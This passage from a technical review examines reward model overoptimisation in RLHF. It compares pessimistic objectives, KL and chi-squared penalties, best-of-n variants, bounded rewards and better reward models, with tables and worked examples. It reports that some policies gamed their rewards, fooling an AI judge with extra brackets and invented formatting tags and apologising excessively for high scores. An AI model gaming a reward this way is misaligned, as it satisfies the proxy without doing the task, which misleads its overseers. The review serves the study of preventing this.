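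Suppose half of the starting policy's answers score 0, half score 1, and one in a million is worthless but scores 10. With β = 0.5, the threshold is almost exactly zero, so answers scoring 0, 1 and 10 get weights of 0, 2 and 20. The method returns the worthless answer about once in 50,000 attempts, however many samples it draws. Best-of-n with a million samples returns it 63% of the time.

The guarantee covers any pattern of errors with the given average size, including the worst one. It doesn't imply that ordinary reward models have the worst-case pattern. If the error were independent and normal, best-of-n would keep improving with n, and pessimism would only slow that improvement.

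Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school-level maths (GSM8K), maths and chemistry exam questions (MMLU) and competition maths (MATH). The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the starting policy, the small language model Phi-3-Mini. Each cell lists inference-time pessimism first and best-of-8,192 second.

| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ARMO-RM (7B) |
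|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism clearly helped on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-n made the answers worse. With Llama-RM, the two methods performed about equally. Many of the other differences are not statistically significant, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also favours pessimism, because they used the best value of β for each case but kept n fixed at 8,192. A developer who could tune β against correct answers could also tune n, and so keep it below the point where best-of-n's accuracy falls.

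### What pessimism costs

Reward models can give an unusual answer very different scores because some of them fail to reward what makes it good. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 3.0 and scores of 3.9, 3.4, 3.0, 1.2 and 3.5. The mean equals the true reward, but the minimum is 1.2, so worst-case optimisation picks the clear answer from the first example, whose true reward is only 2.0. With a variance penalty, the better answer still wins at λ = 0.5, by 2.55 to 1.99, but loses once λ exceeds about 1.15.

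The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so keeping the same ranking requires halving λ. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked well in their experiments, but they had a gold model to check against. Without one, a developer needs human judgements or problems with checkable answers to tell whether a penalty is too strong.

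Pessimistic methods differ in how much computation they need. Ensembles make scoring slower, although Coste and colleagues argue that fine-tuning five copies of an existing model still takes much less computation than pretraining a larger one. They saw little benefit from using more than four or five members. Single-model penalties avoid most of this extra computation, while inference-time pessimism needs many samples for each prompt, as best-of-n does.

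Hsu and colleagues observed the loss of good answers when they tested values of n up to 1,024 on the same kinds of maths and exam questions. Best-of-n often overoptimised as n grew. Inference-time pessimism did not, but its true reward stopped rising early, even with reward models accurate enough to justify more optimisation. A method that adjusts the degree of pessimism to each prompt's distribution of scores reached higher peaks in true reward.

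However, their version of inference-time pessimism may exaggerate the problem. Their paper defines an answer's weight as proportional to its score, without subtracting a threshold. An answer that scores 1.0 is then only twice as likely to be chosen as an equally probable one that scores 0.5, however large the sample. Huang and colleagues subtract a threshold, which allows much stronger selection when β is small.

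## Whether limiting the optimisation is enough

Pessimistic objectives lower the scores of doubtful answers. A simpler response to errors in the proxy reward U is to leave the scores alone and optimise them less. But U usually keeps rising after the true reward V has peaked, so developers can't tell from the scores when to stop. Instead, they limit how far the policy can move, how many answers it can choose from, or how much reward a single answer can receive.

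### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several strengths of the KL penalty, the usual limit on optimisation. At any given KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same whatever the strength. A stronger penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping the training early would have done. This suggests that the penalty controls the amount of optimisation but doesn't direct it towards V rather than the error ε. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

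Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a benefit beyond that of early stopping. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the models' answers with reference answers. The table gives the win rates for each method at its best setting.

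| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

If the KL penalty were only a form of early stopping, it should have done no better than training without a penalty. The choice of algorithm may explain the disagreement. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which already limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that made one update per batch, without that limit, so an explicit penalty may have helped more.

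The "resets" in the table periodically make the current policy the new reference from which the penalty measures distance. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, resets reached higher gold scores than any fixed penalty and raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, resets should give no advantage over a smaller fixed penalty, because i rounds of ideal optimisation produce a policy proportional to π₀ · exp(iU/β), as would one round with a penalty of β/i. The path that training takes must therefore matter, as well as how far the policy ends up from its start.

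Their explanation is that resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy hardly change its reward. They argue that an exploit often sits on a sharp peak, where nearly identical answers get very different scores. If true reward varies smoothly between similar answers, a sharp peak in the proxy must contain error. Gradient regularisation favours flat regions directly by penalising the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's weights. It beat the KL penalty at all three sizes.

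This method should work best on errors that vary abruptly between similar answers. A broad preference for long answers could instead form a flat region, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour flat but incorrect maxima. They did not see this in their experiments.

They also trained models on school-level maths problems with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checked the answer and its format, and the other came from a small language model that was given the correct solution and graded the answer. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

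| Method | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | AI judge, 0.5B | AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the program supplied the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by nearly eight points. When the AI judge supplied it, the larger model failed almost completely without the penalty. Models trained without a penalty learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty is therefore most useful when the reward is easy to exploit, and can hurt performance when the reward is mostly right. Developers have dropped it from several recent large training runs with rule-based rewards.

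Distance from the starting policy is also a poor guide to where the reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares the KL penalty with a method that keeps the policy within the region covered by the reward model's training data. This method avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences than those at which the KL penalty failed. How far a policy has moved doesn't determine whether it is still inside the region that the training data covers.

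*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge for a similar reason. The penalty limits the damage a faulty proxy can do, but the policy still maximises that proxy within a smaller space.

### How heavy tails defeat a KL penalty

A small KL divergence doesn't even guarantee that the damage to the proxy's meaning is small. Suppose that one answer scores 1,000 although it is only average in quality, while all other answers score 0. The starting policy gives the overrated answer with probability 0.0001, and training raises this to 0.01. The average proxy reward rises by 9.9, from 0.1 to 10, but the KL divergence is only

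0.01 · log(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats.

The penalty would outweigh the gain only if β exceeded about 270. The language model experiments described so far used values below 1. The policy also behaves as before 99% of the time, so a small sample of its answers could look normal.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a heavy-tailed proxy reward allows this at any scale. For any target reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target within that divergence. Their proof raises the total probability of all answers scoring above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These answers then contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most roughly

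(c/t) · log(1 / P(U > t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the divergence doesn't shrink. The table shows both cases for c = 10. The average reward rises by about 15 points with the heavy tail and 10 with the exponential one.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence if P(U > t) = 1/t³ | KL divergence if P(U > t) = e^(−t) |
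|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

This result doesn't require the error to be independent of V. A companion theorem shows that if V is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the starting policy must have nearly the same average V. Heavy-tailed error therefore allows unlimited proxy reward with no improvement in the answers.

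The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may never find them. In the second row of the table, answers above the heavy-tailed threshold have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under the starting policy, so no realistic training run would sample one. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on training dynamics. The open reward models they examined looked light-tailed.

They expect a fixed KL budget to work no better than a penalty. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it gives wildly overrated ones, and how overrated those are. More extreme overrating uses more of the budget, leaving less for the other two. Once the proxy reward is large, reducing the quality of ordinary answers lowers the reward less than giving overrated answers less often. They therefore think V would probably end up near its starting level.

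The outlook is much better if V and ε are independent and both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward of the ideal policy then grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided that V has no maximum. As in the normal case, the error doesn't affect how the policy shifts towards higher V. (Strictly, the tails must be lighter than exponential. If ε has a Laplace distribution with scale 1, the average of exp(ε/β) is infinite for β ≤ 1, and no ideal policy exists.)

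In this model, the KL penalty only limits improvement. The penalty is useful, however, against light-tailed errors that depend on the kind of answer, as in the sycophancy example, where a weaker penalty made the answers worse.

### A penalty on rare answers

One alternative is to penalise chi-squared divergence, which is

χ² = E[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] − 1, averaged over answers y that π writes.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, which is only 4.6 when an answer becomes 100 times as probable. In the example of the answer that scores 1,000, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.98, or 27 times the KL divergence.

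Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee based on this quantity. Let r be the correlation between U and V across the starting policy's answers, and suppose that it is positive. Then for any policy that only gives answers the starting policy could give,

(gain in V) / SD(V) ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in U) / SD(U) − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

where SD is the standard deviation over the starting policy's answers and each gain is the change in the average. The term with the square root is the most that a policy at this distance could gain from the part of U that is uncorrelated with V. If U has risen by more than that, V must have risen too. The theorem assumes nothing about tails or independence.

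The bound applies to the example only if the proxy has some correlation with true reward. Suppose every ordinary answer has a proxy reward equal to its true reward, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The overrated answer still scores 1,000 and has a true reward of 0. The correlation r is now about 0.10. When the probability of the overrated answer rises to 0.01, the average proxy reward rises by 0.985 standard deviations, and the square-root term is also 0.985. The guaranteed gain in V is therefore zero, which is also the true gain.

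The theorem suggests maximising the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = SD(U) · √(1 − r²). A more accurate proxy needs a weaker penalty. Developers have to estimate r, which requires some measurements of true reward.

The guarantee covers only policies close to the starting one. Under best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which grows in proportion to n, while the proxy reward grows far more slowly. The table compares the guaranteed gain with the actual gain when V and ε are independent and normal, each with variance 1.

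| n | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 1.15 |
| 100 | −3.47 | 1.77 |

The guarantee is highest at four draws and disappears after 12, although the true reward keeps rising, because the bound has to allow for the worst pattern of errors with the same correlation. If the errors were harmless noise, a developer who relied on the bound would give up most of the available improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues say that their theorem can prevent a fall below the starting level but can't guarantee a rise.

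They tested the KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model, with a large reward model supplying the true reward and a smaller one the proxy. Over five runs, the median true reward was 16.37 for the starting policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. Both penalties therefore avoided a loss of about seven points and added about half a point. The evidence that chi-squared gives better answers than KL is weak, because the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), but its results varied less from run to run.

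Chi-squared had a larger advantage in some of their other environments, where an agent takes many actions in sequence. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Policies that gave slightly less insulin at each step kept their individual actions close to those of the starting policy, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the agent reached worked much better than penalising changes in its actions. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

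### Softer selection and fewer samples

Choosing a small n directly limits the optimisation in best-of-n. Soft best-of-n adds a second control, β. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(U/β). When β is very small, this is almost the same as best-of-n, and when β is very large, the choice hardly depends on the scores.

Suppose that 99 of 100 answers score 1 and the other is worthless but scores 4. Best-of-100 always returns the worthless answer. Soft selection returns it 17% of the time at β = 1 and 80% of the time at β = 0.5, so the protection depends on choosing β well.

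*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, a method for choosing how much to optimise. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards, replaces each proxy reward with its rank, and calculates the point where more optimisation would stop raising the average true reward. For soft best-of-n, this happens when rank and true reward have zero covariance among the answers being selected, so a higher rank no longer goes with a better answer. HedgeTune can also choose n for ordinary best-of-n.

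They also propose best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of samples to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward. A developer could therefore use it to imitate many strengths of KL penalty without retraining the policy each time.

Khalaf and colleagues state that as optimisation increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This would make the best setting easy to find, but the claim is too strong. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward are correct, along with the top 0.1%, and all others are wrong. The accuracy of best-of-n is then

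0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n.

It rises to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at n = 45, and recovers to 63% at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues show that the best-of-n curve can change direction no more often than the calibration curve does. If the calibration curve rises and then falls once, which may be common in practice, the best-of-n curve has a single peak.

In one synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a prompt. From about n = 50, well-tuned soft selection gave a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n. They also tested reward models trained using Coste and colleagues' design, with and without wrong labels. Where best-of-n overoptimised, a tuned β kept the true reward near its peak. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best choice was to ignore the proxy.

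Capping n can work as well as soft selection. Gui and colleagues tested this on held-out prompts, using a cap only where the highest-scoring answers were worse than average. Compared with best-of-32, the caps raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations of task and reward model, and by 9.2 points over the six failing ones. Soft selection based on ranks raised it by 0.68 and 9.2 points.

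The large gain on the failing combinations is less impressive than it sounds, because their best n was 1 or 2 and the caps mostly amounted to not using those reward models. This avoids harm but doesn't improve much on the starting policy's answers.

Both HedgeTune and these caps need examples with known true rewards. Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues that adjusts selection to each prompt, needs only proxy rewards. It gives each sampled answer the weight

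[1 + (q − 1) · U/β]^(1/(q − 1)),

where q lies between 1 and 2. As q approaches 1, the weight approaches exp(U/β), which corresponds to a KL penalty. At q = 2 it is linear in U, which corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer scoring 1.0 is 148 times as likely to win as one scoring 0.5 when q is close to 1, about 2.9 times as likely at q = 1.5, and 1.8 times as likely at q = 2.

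The method sets q = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ measures how closely scores cluster near the maximum and κ₀ is a constant. When high scores are rare, q is close to 1 and selection is aggressive. This is sensible if the high-scoring answers are excellent, but the method would select just as aggressively if they were overrated. Hsu and colleagues' good results suggest that this problem was limited for the reward models they tested.

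### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Reinforcement learning offers another option, which is to bound the reward that a single answer can earn. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replaced each score with

σ(U(x, y) − U(x, y_ref)),

where y_ref is an answer from the starting policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that a person prefers the new answer to the reference. A lead of five points gives a reward of 0.993, and no lead can give more than 1.

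In the first version of the example, where every ordinary answer scores 0, the overrated answer now gets a reward of 1 instead of 1,000, and each ordinary answer gets 0.5. Raising the overrated answer's probability to 0.01 adds only 0.005 to the average reward. A KL penalty with β above about 0.14 outweighs this gain, compared with 270 before. But at β = 0.005, the value in Fu and colleagues' main experiments, the gain would still exceed the penalty.

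Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO on one pass through a preference dataset, and DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting policy. The table gives win rates adjusted for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Weight-averaged reward models (WARM) | 60.7% |
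| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping also bounds the reward, but its limits followed the running average, so they could rise along with the policy's scores. This may explain why clipping failed while a fixed ceiling reduced overoptimisation. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced overoptimisation, lowering the proxy reward but improving the win rate.

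Part of the sigmoid's benefit probably has little to do with Goodhart effects. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. In a second set of experiments, training Gemma2-9B on raw scores eventually made even the proxy reward collapse, which is a training failure rather than overoptimisation. The sigmoid prevented this collapse. It helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and Qwen3-4B improved steadily with or without it.

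Fu and colleagues also report that the sigmoid had a limited effect on the best win rate reached during training. Its main advantage was that the win rate stayed high for longer, so the exact stopping time mattered less. The training reward also levelled off during this period, which gave a practical signal to stop. These results support using bounded rewards to keep the gains from optimisation, but not to reach much better answers.

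Applying a sigmoid to the score doesn't change which answer best-of-n selects, because it preserves the order of the answers to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, it changes how much one outcome counts relative to another. Suppose that one way of answering always scores one point above the reference, while another scores five points above it half the time and one point below it otherwise. The second has the higher average score (2 against 1), but after the sigmoid the first has the higher average reward (0.73 against 0.63). This change helps if the five-point leads are mostly error and hurts if they are real.

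Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a few huge gains and losses can matter more than all the rest. Clipping the reward would penalise a large loss and a ruinous one equally. They add that a bound must apply to each reward separately. If a developer bounded only the average, a policy with heavy-tailed errors could get close to the maximum with almost no KL divergence, and training would then do little to improve its answers.

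## Whether better reward models remove the problem

Capping the reward or the amount of optimisation does not change the reward model's errors. Developers can also try to reduce those errors by training larger reward models, collecting more comparisons, collecting new ones as the policy changes, or adding comparisons that expose a misleading feature. These remedies probably do not all reduce the same errors.

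### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of different sizes on 90,000 comparisons each. In their best-of-n formula, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of model size, and β fell as size increased. In their reinforcement learning formula, V = d · (α − β·log d) with d = √KL, β also fell as size increased, but the same value of α fitted models of every size.

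A modest fall in β can make a large difference, because the peak gold score on the reinforcement learning curve is β · exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises that score from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 nats to about 20.

If α reflects noise and β mostly reflects extremal error, as Gao and colleagues suggest, then larger reward models extrapolate better but are just as noisy. That would be surprising, since they also predict ordinary comparisons better. The value of α may be the same across reward model sizes partly because of the choice of units. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so α is the gold score at a KL divergence of 1 nat. If KL were measured in bits, α would be the gold score at a slightly smaller distance, where the curves for different sizes no longer coincide. The result therefore shows that the fitted curves cross at one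 point, which is weak evidence about noise.

Reward models of every size also improved with more data once they had more than about 2,000 comparisons, and larger ones generally improved faster. With fewer comparisons, they all did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. This threshold contradicted some of OpenAI's internal findings, so it may be specific to this set-up. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times left it unchanged. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

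"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a larger policy did not exploit a given reward model faster, although a more capable policy might be expected to. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. The experiments covered only these two policy sizes.

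### Diminishing returns to comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for the effect of data. In their model, the true reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and contains no information about any others. The best a policy can do is therefore to pick the best of those 2M answers, or of the fraction p of them that are relevant to the prompt. Combining the ceiling on the highest of N normal draws, σ·√(2·log N), with the earlier one on gains at a given KL divergence, σ·√(2·KL), gives

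gain in V ≤ σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))).

The formula implies that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns from additional comparisons. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, and doubling the ceiling requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

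Random labelling mistakes don't change the form of the law. To prove this, Aouad and colleagues take a group of about √(2M) answers, compare every pair once, and rank the answers by how many comparisons they win. In a larger group, each answer is compared more times, so random mistakes average out.

They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern held when they sampled the labels according to the gold model's confidence, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

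A curve in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better with the noisy labels, so the experiment is better evidence for diminishing returns in general than for the square root. It also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. The theory also uses a constant, p, in place of most of what a reward model does, which is to generalise from the answers in its data to answers it has never scored.

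### Fresh feedback in several rounds

The choice of answers to compare may matter as much as their number. As training moves the policy towards unusual answers, developers can have people compare those answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the effect. Suppose there are k rounds (k is now a number of rounds, not a share of variance), each moving the policy a distance of d/k. Suppose also that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)), and the total is

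V = d · (α − β·log d + β·log k).

Splitting the same distance into k rounds raises the true reward by β·d·log k compared with a single round. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, splitting the 20 nats into four rounds would raise it from 1.79 to about 4.3. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

The term α·d doesn't contain k, and they take this to mean that fresh feedback doesn't affect regressional Goodhart. But this follows from the assumption that α stays constant. If developers pool the comparisons from all rounds, each reward model learns from more data than the last, and its chance errors should shrink.

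In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with synthetic labels. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and the policy had 410 million. Most versions used eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score fell sharply below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When each later round restarted from the original policy with a new reward model, the fourth-round gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

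The most informative version trained each reward model on the latest 1,000 instructions alone. It used no more data in the fourth round than in the first, yet it also avoided the collapse. The improvement must have come from comparing the kinds of answers that optimisation produces, which suggests that extremal error was the main cause of the collapse, though this version had only four seeds. Pooling all the comparisons did better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

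When the models were small, combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores or weights worked less well than pooling the data. With 160 million parameters, either averaging the scores or taking the minimum came close to pooling the data by the fourth round.

Wolf and colleagues did not fit the formula with β·d·log k, so their results test it only loosely. The shrinking gains fit a logarithm (log k rises by 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 in the second, third and fourth rounds), but many other curves have that shape. The version closest to the formula's assumptions, in which each round continues from the previous policy, did worst. Its policies overoptimised early and lost variety, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. This result doesn't cleanly refute the formula, which describes dividing a fixed distance into shorter steps, because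 every round ran for 6,000 steps and the first went well past its peak. It does suggest that fresh feedback has to arrive before the policy has badly overoptimised.

Human annotators, unlike a gold model, may miss the same flaw in every round. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that keep adapting to each other can end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

### Updating the reward model without new feedback

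*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that updates the reward model during training without new human comparisons, which are slow to collect. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states (the internal activations behind an answer) as well as the text. After each policy update, it pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, labels the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains a small part of the reward model on those pairs.

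On held-out comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% when it was trained alongside a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with a Llama policy. The Llama policy also improved on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model. Its win rate was 38.2%, compared with 30.2% with a fixed reward model. On Reddit summaries, another policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

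These gains did not come from the self-made labels alone. Updating only the final scoring layer with similar labels lowered the summariser's win rate to 66.9%, and replacing the hidden states with random numbers lowered the Llama policy's win rate to 26.4%. The hidden states therefore seem to carry information about quality that the text-only reward model missed.

Huang, Xia and colleagues illustrate overoptimisation with a reward model that learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologised more and more to earn high scores, and training collapsed. It isn't obvious that R2M would prevent this. If apologetic answers score highest, R2M labels them as preferred and trains the reward model to favour them further. The hidden states might outweigh that effect, but no outside evidence corrects the labels.

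### Comparisons that isolate one quality

Another approach is to change the training data so that misleading features stop predicting the label. In Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in just one of them, and the original and the rewrite form a new comparison. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model should not favour the longer or more polished one. For these pairs the loss is

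−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest when Δ = 0. Developers don't need to know in advance which features are misleading.

In the earlier example of a feature that is half clarity and half wording, Crome would supply pairs in which clarity changes but the phrase "Put simply" stays. This could help the reward model learn a feature that tracks clarity more closely, if training adjusts the whole network and not only the final weights. But if the model that does the rewriting treats a confident tone as part of accuracy, the new comparisons will teach the reward model the same mistake.

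The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons using answers to other prompts.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

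Crome's advantage over RRM comes mostly from safety, and it did worse than RRM in both chat categories. Much of the sensitivity to wording also remained. reWordBench alters test examples in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. A version of Crome that reads both answers together was 19.8% less accurate on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with a 21.5% loss for RRM.

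Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model under best-of-n selection. At n = 4, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection in 28.1% of cases and the ordinary model's in 13.9%, with the rest tied. At n = 32 the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. The lead grew because ties became rarer. With ties excluded, Crome won 67% of comparisons at both values. Crome therefore selects better answers, but these figures don't show the ordinary reward model beginning to fail. n = 32, or about 2.5 nats, may be too little optimisation for that to appear. The safety results are more encouraging. On harmful prompts, Crome's selections complied less often, and this advantage widened as n grew, while refusal rates on harmless prompts were similar.

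### Errors that help and errors that stall training

It seems natural that a reward model with fewer errors would produce a better policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that this can fail for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. These methods change the policy in small steps, and the path matters as well as the destination. In the simplest version of their model, each answer has a logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the answer's probability. During training the logit grows at the rate

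π(y) · (U(y) − average U).

An answer that is already common therefore gains faster than a rare one with the same advantage. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. With a perfect reward model, the average reward is −0.62. The mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast as the best answer's, which grows at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer nearly all the time. By then the best answer is very rare and only 0.2 points above average, so training almost stops.

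If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the best answer is the only one above average, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

The same mechanism makes some apparently mild errors harmful. If a common answer has a true reward of −1 but the reward model gives it 0.8, training can stall on it even though the best answer still scores higher. Ordinary overoptimisation, by contrast, requires a bad answer to outscore good ones. Other errors hardly matter, such as wrong scores for answers that still score below the average or that are extremely improbable at the start. The result for improbable answers somewhat supports the doubt that training would ever find the very rare, hugely overrated answers in the theorems on heavy tails,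 although it assumes bounded rewards and limited training time.

The proofs cover only a single prompt and a simplified policy with exact gradients, but an experiment on following instructions suggests that the effect also occurs in practice. Each prompt set two constraints on the answer, and Qwen3-1.7B was rewarded with either half a point for each constraint it met or one point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

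Accuracy is a questionable way to rank reward models, because it counts every misranked pair of answers equally. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models and measured the gain in true reward with a separate gold model. The rank correlation between accuracy and this gain was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. A modified accuracy, which ignores mistakes among answers that score below the policy's average, usually had a higher correlation with the gain, but it was still below 0.4.

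Wen and colleagues found the stronger correlation under PPO among variants of a single reward model. Gao and colleagues also studied one family of reward models, and found weak evidence that those with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. Accuracy may be a reasonable guide to whether more data or cleaner labels have improved a particular reward model, but it is a much poorer guide to which of several published reward models will train a given policy best.
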